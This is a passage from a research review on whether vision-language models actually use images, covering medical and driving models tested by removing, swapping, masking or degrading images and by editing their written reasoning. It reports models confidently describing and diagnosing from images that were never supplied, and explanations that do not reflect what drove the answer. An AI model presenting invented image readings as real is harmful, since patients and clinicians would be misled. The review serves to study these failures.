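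Editing images gives a more direct measurement. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) tests how much open VLMs rely on cues such as the surrounding scene or text in the picture. For the scene, it uses inpainting to erase an object but leave the things that usually accompany it, then asks the model whether the object is there. A model might still report an erased fork beside a plate and knife. As a control, it asks about an unrelated absent object, such as a surfboard, in the same edited image. Reliance on the scene is the difference between the two error rates, so a model that wrongly reports a fork in 40% of the images and a surfboard in 10% would score 0.30. The subtraction largely removes the effect of general damage from the inpainting, which the deletion test can't ensure.

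They combine this with ordinary accuracy to predict errors on new images:

$$\text{predicted error} = \text{ordinary error} + \text{reliance} \times \text{share of questions where the cue misleads}.$$

If model A has an ordinary error of 0.05 and a reliance on the cue of 0.4, and model B has 0.10 and 0.1, A is better only while the cue misleads on less than a sixth of the questions. At 80%, the predicted errors are 0.37 for A and 0.18 for B. The user needs to estimate that share for the new images but doesn't have to run every model on them. Calibrating the estimate took 650 to 1,200 labelled examples.

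A model's reliance on pasted words predicted whether it would be fooled by real handwritten stickers naming the wrong object. The rank correlation was 0.76 over 30 models and 0.93 over nine that were not used to design the reliance score. In a test with predictions fixed in advance, on new images where most questions were misleading, choosing a model by this score instead of by ordinary error cut the error rate from 30.4% to 18.8% on two collections. It made no clear difference on a third, COCO, because nearly all the models handled the misleading questions there well. On another benchmark, a model's general tendency to answer "yes" predicted failures better than reliance did.

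Confidence scores would not have provided the same warning. When models were misled by a pasted statement that a visible object was absent, their confidence still averaged 0.86, compared with 0.94 on clean images.

Someone has to name a cue before editing the image to test for it. Heatmaps can suggest cues, but each needs its own edit to test it, because models that relied heavily on text in the image were not consistently the ones that relied on the scene.

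## Medical models tested by removing image evidence

Tests for misleading cues only cover cues that someone has thought of. Researchers can avoid this limit by deleting the X-ray, or blacking out the region that should support the answer, and running the model again. If the answer and its explanation do not change, they did not depend on the removed evidence.

That conclusion calls for caution when the whole image has been removed. A model may be able to guess "pneumonia" from the question alone and still use the X-ray when it has one. To find out how a model uses an image it is given, researchers have to change the image and keep the question the same.

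### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent models 200 questions about images without attaching any images. The models were versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models described the missing image with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. The researchers call such a response a mirage.

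The models described the missing images in detail. When asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, each listing the structures that supposedly identified it. Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed a stroke from a nonexistent brain scan. When the researchers repeated such requests 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image, Gemini 3 Pro's diagnoses were skewed towards disease, including heart attacks and melanoma.

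A routine instruction in the prompt to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. The companies' chat applications detected a missing image more often than the same models did through the programming interface, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" removed most of that advantage. Hospital software could easily create this situation by listing a scan that failed to upload.

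### Benchmark scores without images

Asadi and colleagues also ran four of the models on six sets of questions about images or videos, three of them medical. Without the images, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. The figure for individual sets ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical sets towards the top.

These percentages overstate how much the models worked out from the text, because some guesses are correct. On yes-or-no questions, a model that normally scores 75% would keep two-thirds of its accuracy by guessing at random. GPT-5.1 answered 65.5% of the questions in MedXpertQA-MM correctly with images and 43.9% without them, so it kept 67% of its accuracy. The questions have five options, so random guessing would score 20%. Subtracting that from both scores leaves 45.5 and 23.9 points, and the share kept falls to 52.5%, which is still high for questions meant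 to test the reading of medical images.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that cannot process images, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large collection about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it beat every VLM they compared it with, and the average radiologist by more than 10%. Its written explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

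The result reflects how the questions are written more than how well radiologists read X-rays, because the small model had seen 100,000 examples of the collection's phrasing and wrong options and the radiologists had not. In an earlier reader study, reported in *ReXVQA* (2025), three radiologists scored 66%, 70% and 77%, while MedGemma, Google's medical VLM, scored 84%. If a model can beat radiologists on these questions using text patterns alone, MedGemma's lead is weak evidence that it reads X-rays better than they do.

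Developers often look for questions that don't need the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. GPT-5.1 scored lower under this instruction than when Asadi and colleagues left the image out without comment. On MMMU-Pro, a set covering 30 academic subjects, it did worse in 23 subjects and better in five. The researchers suggest that a model told to guess reasons cautiously from the obvious content of the question, while a model that proceeds as if it had an image also draws on patterns it learned from similar questions, including ones it could not easily put into words. They acknowledge that they inferred this from the model's behaviour. The guessing instruction also asked for a written reason, which may have changed the answers too. Whatever the cause, developers who ask for guesses will miss many questions that a model can answer without the image.

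Their remedy is to delete every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without its image. This removed about three-quarters of the questions in three benchmarks. On the remaining questions in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is below chance because each question has at most five options. Deleting the questions that models guessed correctly leaves a higher proportion whose wording points to a wrong answer, so the new score probably understates how well the model can interpret images. The researchers recommend using the cleaned benchmarks only to compare the models used in the cleaning.

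They don't claim that models never use images, and a high score without images can't show that.

### Later models

*Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The prompt claimed that one image was attached, gave the patient's age, sex and race, and asked for a diagnosis of a chest X-ray, brain scan or skin mole. The models filled in a form that let them leave the diagnosis blank. Each prompt was run 100 times.

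Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a diagnosis in at most 3% of responses for any of these patients, and usually in none. GPT-5.4 gave diagnoses for all 36 combinations of patient and image type. For a 32-year-old Black man's X-ray, 77 of its 100 responses diagnosed sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. Claude Opus 4.7 refused for 30 of the 36 combinations, but diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 responses for a 65-year-old white man with a "skin mole". When Vohra wrote "skin lesion" instead, it refused every time. Someone who tested only one of those phrases would have reached the wrong conclusion about how this model behaves.

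Melanoma is more common in older white men, and sarcoidosis in Black Americans, so these may be reasonable guesses from the patient's description, but the models were wrong to present them as readings of an image. Claude did give the basis for one diagnosis, calling it "suspected, based on demographics and classic pattern", which is probably a faithful explanation even though the answer was not grounded in an image.

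In 62 of its 94 melanoma responses, Claude acknowledged in its written reasoning that there was no image but still entered melanoma in the diagnosis field. Software that copied only the diagnosis into a patient's record would have left out the warning that a doctor reading the text would have seen.

A blank or unrelated image can cause the same failure. In one example from *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), InternVL3-38B, an open model, located a mass in the pituitary gland whether it received the right image, an unrelated one or a blank one. The paper's detector sorted images into these three categories with 84.5% to 88.4% accuracy across 14 models. The leading commercial models did about as well when asked to assess the image themselves, but some older open models did very badly. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) instead changes the training objective so that models learn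 to withhold an answer when the image is blank or wrong.

### Swapping and masking X-rays

Lotfinia and colleagues tested how models use an X-ray they have received. They asked eight open systems yes-or-no questions, then replaced the X-ray with another patient's. They also blacked out either the region a radiologist had marked as showing the disease or a region of the same size elsewhere, usually its mirror image. The table gives the share of correct answers that changed, excluding two language models that received no images.

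| System | Patient with opposite finding | Patient with same finding | Marked region hidden | Other region hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-only classifier | 59.5% | 17.7% | 6.3% | 2.8% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6% | 22.3% | 29.8% | 9.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53.5% | 23.9% | 33.5% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4% | 25.7% | 17.5% | 13.5% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15.0% | 13.6% | too few cases | too few cases |
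| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med, a medical VLM, answered "yes" to every question. Mistral's answers changed about as often when the finding stayed the same as when it was reversed, so the changes did not reflect the disease. The other three VLMs clearly used the image, but when a replacement X-ray reversed the correct answer, they repeated about half of the answers they had originally got right. Some of those unchanged answers may be misreadings of the new X-ray, because the three VLMs and the classifier got only 60% to 69% of the replacement X-rays right.

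Testing only by removing the image would have given a different impression of two of these models. Qwen3-VL kept 64.3% of its correct answers with no image, which suggests it hardly needs one, but nearly half of its correct answers changed when the image was swapped for one from a patient with the opposite finding. Gemma-4 refused to answer any question about a finding without an image, and it replied to most photographs of a cat with "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest". It still kept almost as many correct answers as Qwen3-VL after the swap, so a model that detects a missing X-ray may still make poor use of one it is given.

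Lotfinia and colleagues also found that the models were no more confident in correct answers that depended on the marked region than in correct answers that did not. Filtering answers by confidence would therefore not select the grounded ones. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored between 50% and 73%. The ranking was the opposite in ReXVQA, though the questions differed.

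In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of a mirage inside two open models while the image was present. They labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave nearly the same response without the image. Linear probes on the models' hidden states identified such answers with 57% to 75% accuracy on pairs of matched examples, where guessing would score 50%. Probes that used the difference between two matched answers reached 71% to 98%, but a hospital with a single answer would have no matched answer to compare it with. The label is also only a proxy, since a model can give the same answer for different reasons with and without an image. Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that some mirages come from language habits and others from an imagined picture in the model's internal representations, but leave testing this to later work.

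### Medical heatmaps compared with the effect of hiding patches

*Attention Without Grounding*, by Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), tests whether the heatmaps of medical VLMs mark the evidence behind the models' answers. It focuses on MedGemma-4B, both the original and two versions fine-tuned to answer reworded questions consistently. It compares these with Qwen3-VL-8B and two VLMs built for chest X-rays, LLaVA-RAD and CheXagent. Two X-ray classifiers with Grad-CAM heatmaps serve as controls to show that the tests can detect a good heatmap.

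The researchers began with 637 X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes around the findings. For the original MedGemma, the overlap between the most attended patches and the correct box was 0.037, lower than the overlap with boxes moved to one side (0.042) or random boxes placed far away (0.052).

In a second collection, of 643 cases, radiologists had outlined the disease pixel by pixel. No VLM heatmap had more than 22% of its total weight inside the outline, whereas both classifiers clearly beat shuffled controls on every measure. After fine-tuning of all its layers, MedGemma's attention map had its brightest point inside the outline in 42.9% of cases and 21.4% of its weight there, compared with 37.5% and 20.9% for DenseNet121, one of the classifiers. These results are much closer than the clean contrast the paper presents. The attention maps of Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-RAD did fail badly,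 with the brightest point almost never inside the outline.

A heatmap in the right place may still misrepresent the model, so the third test did not rely on where the disease was. The software divided each X-ray into a grid of 16 by 16, hid each of the 256 patches in turn and recorded how far the model's preference for its answer fell:

$$\delta_{r,c} = m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{patch } (r,c) \text{ hidden}},$$

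where $m$ is the margin in favour of the answer. A large positive $\delta$ means that the patch supported the answer. If attention shows what the model relied on, heavily attended patches should have a large $\delta$, and the rank correlation between the two should be positive.

| Model | Correlation of attention with δ | Share of effect inside radiologist's box | Share of attention inside box |
|---|---|---|---|
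| MedGemma, original | −0.098 | 0.148 | 0.087 |
| MedGemma, five layers fine-tuned | −0.050 | 0.147 | 0.085 |
| MedGemma, all layers fine-tuned | −0.168 | 0.180 | 0.091 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (8 by 8 grid) | −0.117 | 0.031 | 0.198 |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 0.005 | 0.066 |

The correlation was negative for every model except LLaVA-RAD. MedGemma relied on the radiologist's box more than its attention map suggested. A fifth of Qwen3-VL's attention fell in the box, but hiding patches there accounted for little of the total effect. Its attention was nearly uniform in the examples shown, so much of that fifth may reflect the size of the boxes.

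LLaVA-RAD's positive correlation is not evidence of a good heatmap. The model gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so hiding one patch can hardly have affected its answers. A rank correlation ignores how large the effects of hiding patches are. If the largest drop in the margin were 0.002 and the next 0.001, the patches would still have a ranking, and attention could match it by following a faint image feature that never decides an answer.

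A correlation of −0.1 means that attention is almost useless for identifying which patches mattered. It does not show that the model relied on the dark areas of the map. On a third collection, VinDr-CXR, the correlations for MedGemma were slightly positive, between 0.05 and 0.06. Integrated gradients did no better than attention on the 637 X-rays, with correlations between −0.21 and −0.28 when the researchers ignored the direction of each patch's effect.

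RISE, which also works by hiding parts of the image, had a correlation of only about 0.01 with the patch test. Sadanandan and Behzadan explain that the models barely responded to RISE's random masks. But if two ways of hiding the evidence give unrelated maps, the patch map may be an uncertain standard. The paper gives no patch correlation for the classifiers, so their results can't settle this. In a related test that restored the image piece by piece, following the order given by DenseNet121's heatmap beat a random order by 0.024, and the effects for the VLMs were no larger.

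CheXagent doesn't expose the attention weights that the other tests need, so the researchers checked only whether its answers depended on the region the radiologist had boxed. On VinDr-CXR, hiding that region lowered the answer's margin by 0.568 more than hiding a random region of the same size. On the 637 X-rays used earlier, the difference was 0.038, with a confidence interval that included zero. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that VinDr-CXR's style of annotation matches what CheXagent learned in training. The two collections may also differ in their patients and their mix of findings, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. A hospital can't assume that a specialist model shown to use the right region on one collection will also do so on its own X-rays.

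The fine-tuned versions of MedGemma answered reworded questions more consistently, but a model can be consistent without using the X-ray. After all layers were fine-tuned, up to 77.9% of answers stayed the same when the image was removed.

### Objections to hiding parts of an X-ray

As in other masking tests, a model may change its answer because of the grey or black square itself. Lotfinia and colleagues' second mask measures this directly by hiding an irrelevant region. It changed 13.5% of Qwen3-VL's correct answers, compared with 17.5% for the marked region, so most of the apparent dependence on the disease may be a reaction to the mask. For Gemma-4 the gap was wider, at 9.6% compared with 29.8%. Sadanandan and Behzadan tried other fills and never obtained a positive correlation for attention. With CheXagent on VinDr-CXR, blurring the box had a larger effect than greying it out, which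 suggests that the grey square itself did not cause the effect.

The size of the patches can also make real evidence look unimportant. If a chest film 40 cm across is divided into 16 columns, each patch is 2.5 cm wide. A 1 cm nodule can lie across the border between two patches, so hiding either one leaves part of it visible. An enlarged heart covers dozens of patches, so its outline remains obvious when any one of them is hidden. Both effects could pull the correlations towards zero even for an accurate heatmap, but they don't readily explain why the correlations were negative.

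In Lotfinia and colleagues' study, hiding the marked region of the X-ray changed only 6.3% of the image-only classifier's correct answers, even though this classifier never sees the question's wording and followed the swapped X-rays better than any VLM. An unchanged answer therefore does not show that a model ignores the image. The classifier must have had enough evidence elsewhere in the film, or a large enough margin that losing the region did not change its answer from yes to no. The remaining evidence could be legitimate, or it could be a shortcut such as a sign of how the hospital took the film.

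Radiologists' boxes don't always contain all the valid evidence. When part of a lung collapses, the windpipe may shift and the diaphragm may rise, and both signs can be well outside a box around the collapsed part. For that finding, three of the four systems that used the image kept all their correct answers when the box was hidden. A heatmap that highlighted the windpipe would score badly against the box but might be right. This objection applies to the overlap tests but not to the patch correlations, which compare attention with the model's behaviour without using boxes.

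### Editing a medical model's reasoning

Testing written reasons requires a different intervention. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) changed one clinical detail, such as "enlarged" to "normal", in the reasoning that LLaVA-Med and MedGemma had written about medical images. They then checked whether the answer changed to the one the edited text implied. A language model made the edits and judged what they implied.

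They gave the model the edited text in two ways. They either included it in a new prompt as "Evidence" or put it where the model's own reasoning would go and let the model continue from there to an answer.

| Share of answers that followed the edit | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Edit supplied as evidence | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| Edit placed in the model's own reasoning | 73.5% | 61.6% |

Rewording the text without changing its meaning altered at most 3.3% of answers, so the models were responding to the clinical detail. The second method is closer to what a doctor wants to know, which is whether the reasons on the screen could have determined the answer, and by that measure they usually could. Telling LLaVA-Med that the text was "your own earlier finding", without placing it in the reasoning, reduced the share to 16.0%, so describing text as the model's own does not have the same effect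 as putting it in the reasoning.

However, LLaVA-Med's reasons averaged only 11 words, and many practically stated the answer. If the question is whether the heart is enlarged and the reasoning has been changed to describe it as normal, the model can answer by repeating the reasoning. LLaVA-Med also did not follow the requested format of reasoning followed by an answer, so the experiment shows how it behaves when reasoning comes first, which may not be how it reached its original answers.

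Edits that swapped left and right had the least effect. Even when the edit was placed in the model's own reasoning, LLaVA-Med's answer followed it in 5 of 29 cases (17.2%) and MedGemma's in 18 of 38 (47.4%). For edits about whether a finding was present, the rates were 86.0% and 74.3%. The left-right samples are small, but the stated side often had no influence on the answer, and an explanation that names the wrong side is dangerous in medicine.

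An answer that follows the written reasoning may still not depend on the image. When Bhowal and colleagues replaced the image with a grey rectangle and supplied the edited text as evidence, the share of MedGemma's answers that changed rose from 55.9% to 68.3%, so the image had been preventing some answers from changing. The rise was only 2.4 points for LLaVA-Med. The same model family answered "yes" to every X-ray question in Lotfinia and colleagues' test. LLaVA-Med's answers can follow reasoning that describes an image the model has barely used.

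### Degrading medical images step by step

In hospitals, poor images are more common than missing ones. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Imam, Marew and Yaqub, 2026) tested five medical VLMs on five types of imaging and found that image corruption severely reduced their performance. Fine-tuning the image encoder on a few examples from varied sources helped. A larger benchmark, *MedQ-Deg* (2026), covered 40 medical VLMs. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (Hao and Floresca, 2026) reports that *MedQ-Deg* found that agreement among repeated answers stayed high, or even rose, as accuracy collapsed.

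Hao and Floresca selected questions that a model answered correctly and with fairly high certainty on the clean image, then followed each case as they added noise or blur in steps until the image was completely black. Every question included an option to decline. Only MedGemma gave enough suitable answers. LLaVA-Med chose the same letter for nearly every image, and Ovis declined to answer almost everything in two of the three collections.

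They looked closely at the first step where confident correct answers were no more common than the largest class in the sample, so that always giving one fixed answer would have done as well. At that point MedGemma responded as follows:

| Images | Damage | Still gave an answer | Gave a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinas | noise | 64.8% | 37.9% |
| Retinas | blur | 16.0% | 8.6% |
| Skin lesions | noise | 100% | 63.6% |
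| Skin lesions | blur | 100% | 65.0% |
| Radiology scans | noise | 84.4% | 17.2% |
| Radiology scans | blur | 86.7% | 19.5% |

Hao and Floresca call every answer at this step a mirage, right or wrong, which is a much broader definition than that of Asadi and colleagues. With noisy radiology scans, about 80% of MedGemma's answers were still correct, and the model may well have been using what remained of the image. The skin results are more worrying because MedGemma almost never declined to answer, although nearly two-thirds of its answers were wrong.

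When given completely black images, which contain no diagnostic information, MedGemma diagnosed actinic keratosis, a sun-damage lesion, in all 346 skin cases and answered 113 of the 128 radiology questions. On 37 of the radiology questions, its answer stayed correct at every noise level, including fully black, and the correct answer to 34 of them was "no". A standard robustness test would count these 37 answers as successes.

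MedGemma's refusals to answer depended on where the option to decline stood in the list, so they can't be taken as evidence that the model had detected that an image was black. It chose the option for all 256 black retinal images when it was listed last, but for none of them when the researchers moved it to the beginning or the middle. By contrast, Fauzan and Surya's small models had used a similar option sensibly in thick fog, at least on multiple-choice questions.

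## Driving models tested by editing the scene or the stated reasoning

### Questions about road scenes

Like medical models, driving models can answer fluently without a usable image. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested 12 VLMs on questions about road scenes, using clean images, images degraded in 15 ways ranging from fog to a crashed camera, and completely black images. Questions about how another road user was moving had three answer options, so random guessing would score about 33%.

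| Model | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, black images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

People scored 93.3% with clean images.

The questions give clues by naming the camera and the object's position in the picture, and most vehicles in driving datasets are going ahead. LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" however the images were damaged. If it did the same on clean images, about half of the right answers must have been "going ahead", and GPT-4o's 59% is only nine points above what that answer alone would score. The last three models in the table lost far more accuracy. Two of them fell below the guessing rate, possibly because they declined to choose, which would be the right response to a black image.

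Xie and colleagues also asked the models what the test car would do next. The seven models above scored between 23% and 37% on clean images. Guessing would score 25%, so replacing the images with black ones could not lower accuracy much. GPT-4o's free-text suggestions for what the car should do earned an average grade of 75.8 with clean images and 73.2 with black ones. The grader was GPT-3.5, an older language model, and general advice such as keeping a safe distance can sound right in almost any scene.

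When the researchers mentioned in the question that the image was damaged, most models' accuracy fell, and some replied that they couldn't tell how the object was moving. These models could apparently recognise the damage but didn't report it unprompted.

In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) asked six small open models yes-or-no questions, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights. When given a blank image, the models often still recommended an action confidently. With real images, models with the same accuracy could make very different errors. PaliGemma and SmolVLM both answered 66.7% of the bad-weather questions correctly. PaliGemma did about equally well whether the right answer was "yes" or "no", but SmolVLM got 85.8% of the "no" questions right and only 43.8% of the "yes" questions, so a driver who relied on it would miss many warnings.

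The researchers then added artificial fog, rain or snow to clear scenes. On average, the models changed 29.2% of their answers, ranging from 13.4% for Moondream to 39.3% for PaliGemma. The paper treats a low rate as a sign that a model isn't using the image, but the rate counts both correct and incorrect changes. Fog should change the answer about headlights, for example, but not the answer about a nearby pedestrian. Moondream's low rate is more informative alongside its accuracy on clear daytime scenes, which was only 36.6% because it kept recommending unnecessary precautions.

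Negating a question reverses the right answer, so a model that ignored the word "not" would get wrong exactly the questions it had got right before. Moondream scored 60.1% on the original questions and 36.6% on the negated ones, close to the 39.9% it would have scored by ignoring every "not". LLaVA-OneVision scored 44.2% on the negated questions, compared with the 21.7% it would have scored by ignoring every "not", so it must have taken account of the word in some questions but not in others. Only Qwen2.5-VL coped well, with 76.2% on the originals and 73.4% on the negated questions.

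### Confidence in glare and fog

In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) measured how glare, fog, motion blur and smeared patches on the lens affect the confidence of five models. One was Alpamayo-1.5, NVIDIA's open driving VLA, which can also answer questions. They ranked answers by an internal score that combines the spread of the model's token probabilities with how much the answer depends on the most relevant parts of the image.

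On 1,000 questions from French driving theory tests, no model lost more than 2.2 points of accuracy under any of the four kinds of damage, but the AUROC of the confidence score lay between 0.49 and 0.57 for every model, even on clean images. With 1,000 questions, chance can move an AUROC by about 0.04 in either direction, so most of these values are hard to distinguish from the 0.5 expected of random confidence scores.

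The steady accuracy could mean the models coped with the damage, or that they made little use of the pictures even when they were undamaged. Theory questions depend partly on knowing the rules of the road. Testing the models with black images would help distinguish the two explanations.

Damage mattered more on NuScenes-QA-mini, whose questions require finding, counting and comparing objects. Glare did the most harm there:

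| Model | Accuracy, clean → glare | AUROC, clean → glare | ECE, clean → glare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1% → 29.5% | 0.67 → 0.60 | 0.50 → 0.63 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0% → 29.8% | 0.64 → 0.55 | 0.55 → 0.63 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5% → 37.2% | 0.65 → 0.52 | 0.30 → 0.40 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3% → 36.4% | 0.62 → 0.55 | 0.24 → 0.22 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 50.0% → 45.1% | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.19 → 0.22 |

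Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell by almost 13 points in glare. If the model was overconfident at every level, these figures put its average confidence at about 0.92 on clean images and 0.93 in glare. Confidence also stayed high in the fog and low-light tests on small models. One measure isn't enough to assess a model's confidence. DriveFusionQA, a model trained for driving questions, had slightly better accuracy and calibration in glare, but its confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones less well.

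Mammen and colleagues also tried a method that emphasises the image regions a model attends to. It raised Alpamayo's accuracy on the theory questions by 7.4 points on clean images, but made its confidence less reliable on all three measures they used.

### Editing the reasons behind a trajectory

A VLA that writes "slow down for the pedestrian" and then slows down may have slowed for some other reason. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu and colleagues keep the images fixed, edit the model's written text, and have the model produce a new trajectory from the edited text.

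They measure the average distance between the new trajectory and the one the model produces from its own text. Any change of wording may shift a trajectory a little, so they repeat the measurement with a paraphrase that keeps the meaning, and subtract:

$$\Delta = D(\text{edited reason}) - D(\text{paraphrase}).$$

Finally they divide $\Delta$ by the distance the trajectory moves when they blank the cameras. For Alpamayo-1.5, rewriting the decision (for example, changing "nudge left" to "nudge right") moved the trajectory 0.64 m further than a paraphrase did. Blanking the cameras moved it 3.28 m, so the ratio is about 19%. No other edit to the meaning had a larger effect on any of the four models:

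| Model | Text deleted | Meaningless filler | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 17% | 10% | 1% | 4% |
| ORION | 7% | 8% | −1% | 4% | 1% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 1% | 15% | 3% | 2% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0% | 3% | 19% | 18% | 14% |

(ORION's figures come from a different set of driving scenes. AutoVLA responded most to missing or meaningless text on both sets.)

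AutoVLA and ORION needed some text in the usual place, but its meaning mattered less. Reversing ORION's stated decision moved its trajectory no further than paraphrasing it did. By contrast, deleting Alpamayo-1.5's reason had almost no effect, probably because the images and the car's recent motion already implied much the same plan, but a contradictory reason moved the trajectory away from that plan.

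Manalu and colleagues call this coupling weak. The comparison with blank cameras may make it look weaker than it is, since blanking removes the road, the traffic and everything else at once. The rewritten decision moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory 2.1 m further than a paraphrase did, which is more than half the width of a typical lane. Some resistance to false text is also desirable, because a car shouldn't swerve into a truck that its cameras show just because its text has changed.

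The measure also records how far the trajectory moved but not whether it moved as the edited text instructed. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested the direction of the change by inserting prewritten reasoning into models in the CARLA driving simulator. On an empty road, text about a pedestrian or a car ahead shortened the distance that Alpamayo-1.5 planned to cover in two seconds by 0.35 to 0.39 m. Text calling for acceleration lengthened it by 0.08 m. When the researchers inserted the imaginary car at every step, the vehicle had travelled 20 m less than usual after 5.9 seconds. As a control, they inserted the model's own text in the same way, and the single-step plans didn't change.

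The effects were three to five times weaker for the earlier Alpamayo-R1. Nguyen and colleagues credit reinforcement learning that rewarded Alpamayo-1.5 for matching its actions to its reasons. But Alpamayo-1.5 also has a stronger underlying VLM and more training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the reward's effect. Both models trained on real roads, and CARLA's artificial scenes may have made them rely more on the text. The researchers therefore treat the effect sizes as upper limits.

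### Removing the object that the reason mentions

Manalu and colleagues also edited the scene by erasing an object that the model had given as its reason, along with the object's shadow and reflections, from every camera view. They then ran the model again. They made 157 such edits for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. After the edits, the models no longer mentioned the erased object.

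The trajectory didn't always follow the new reason. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5 first planned to nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck gone, its stated reasoning changed to nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its trajectory stayed about the same. The researchers inspected the cases by hand and reported no rate, so it is unclear how common such mismatches were.

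The updated text is encouraging but limited evidence of faithfulness, because a model that only described the visible scene would also stop mentioning an erased truck, even if the truck had never affected its steering.

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) added sensor noise, fog and other disturbances to 1,996 scenes for Alpamayo-R1. The model's trajectories deviated 5.3 times as much when its written reason changed as when it stayed the same. A changed reason could be a useful warning sign, but it may not have caused the deviation, because thick fog could alter the text and the trajectory separately.

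### Left of the car or left of the lane

Manalu and colleagues also examined unedited outputs. They selected scenes in which a model's stated reason committed it to going left or right, and checked which side the trajectory ended on. AutoVLA went the stated way in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset and 66 of 74 on another. Alpamayo-1.5 did so in 71 of 155 scenes (46%), and Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121. Read literally, "left" and "right" in the Alpamayo models' reasons predict the trajectory's side no better than chance.

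But "nudge left" means left within the lane, while the researchers measured the endpoint from the car's starting position and heading. On a bend the two can disagree. A car that follows a curve of radius $R$ for a distance $s$ ends up about

$$y \approx \frac{s^2}{2R}$$

to the side of its original heading. At 10 m/s, a car covers 64 m during the 6.4 seconds of an Alpamayo trajectory. On a gentle right-hand curve with a radius of 500 m, it would end about 4 m to the right without any steering within the lane. A nudge of one metre to the left would still count as going right.

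*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) reports a case in which Alpamayo-1.5, on a road that curved right, wrote that it would nudge left around a trash bin. Its trajectory ended 6.58 m to the right of the car's initial heading, but relative to its lane the car moved left, as the text described, from 0.96 m right of the centre to 0.54 m left of it.

AutoVLA's high score may partly reflect a different kind of manoeuvre. Its "left" and "right" trajectories ended a median of about 7 m apart, which suggests turns at junctions, where measuring from the car or from the lane makes little difference.

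The mismatch may not explain everything. Left and right bends should largely cancel out over many scenes, so nudges of a metre to each side would still leave the median endpoints about 2 m apart. The gap for Alpamayo-1.5 was only 0.01 m. Perhaps the nudges were smaller, the car had returned to the middle of its lane by the end, or the bends in the 155 scenes didn't cancel out. Measuring the same trajectories against the lane would help settle the question.

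People who judged Alpamayo-1.5's trajectories with the road in view found that they matched the stated reasons much more often. Yu and colleagues collected 150 pairs of reasons and trajectories in a simulator built from real drives. They first excluded 50 pairs whose reasons misdescribed the scene, proposed something unsafe or made no sense. In 74 of the remaining 100, the trajectory carried out the stated manoeuvre. The 74% covers braking and following as well as steering, and the researchers chose the scenes for variety, so it doesn't directly replace the 46%. But it does suggest that 46% underestimates how often the model does what it has written.

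Timing can produce false mismatches too. Nguyen and colleagues found that when Alpamayo-1.5 was 10 to 20 m from a stopped car blocking its lane, its speed changes matched its text only 13% of the time as it approached. The model had often braked early and was already crawling while still writing that it should slow down.

### Why consistent reasoning can be unfaithful

Better measurement would establish whether the text and the trajectory agree, but agreement doesn't show that the text had any influence. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, work out how the two properties are related. They treat driving as a chain. From an observation $o$ the model writes a scene description $z_1$, then a justification $z_2$, then a decision $z_3$ such as "yield", and finally outputs a trajectory $a$. They call the reasoning faithful if each stage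 depends only on the one before it:

$$p(z_1,z_2,z_3,a \mid o) = p(z_1\mid o)\;p(z_2\mid z_1)\;p(z_3\mid z_2)\;p(a\mid z_3).$$

In such a model, changing the decision from "keep lane" to "turn right" must produce a right turn, because the image can affect the plan only through the decision.

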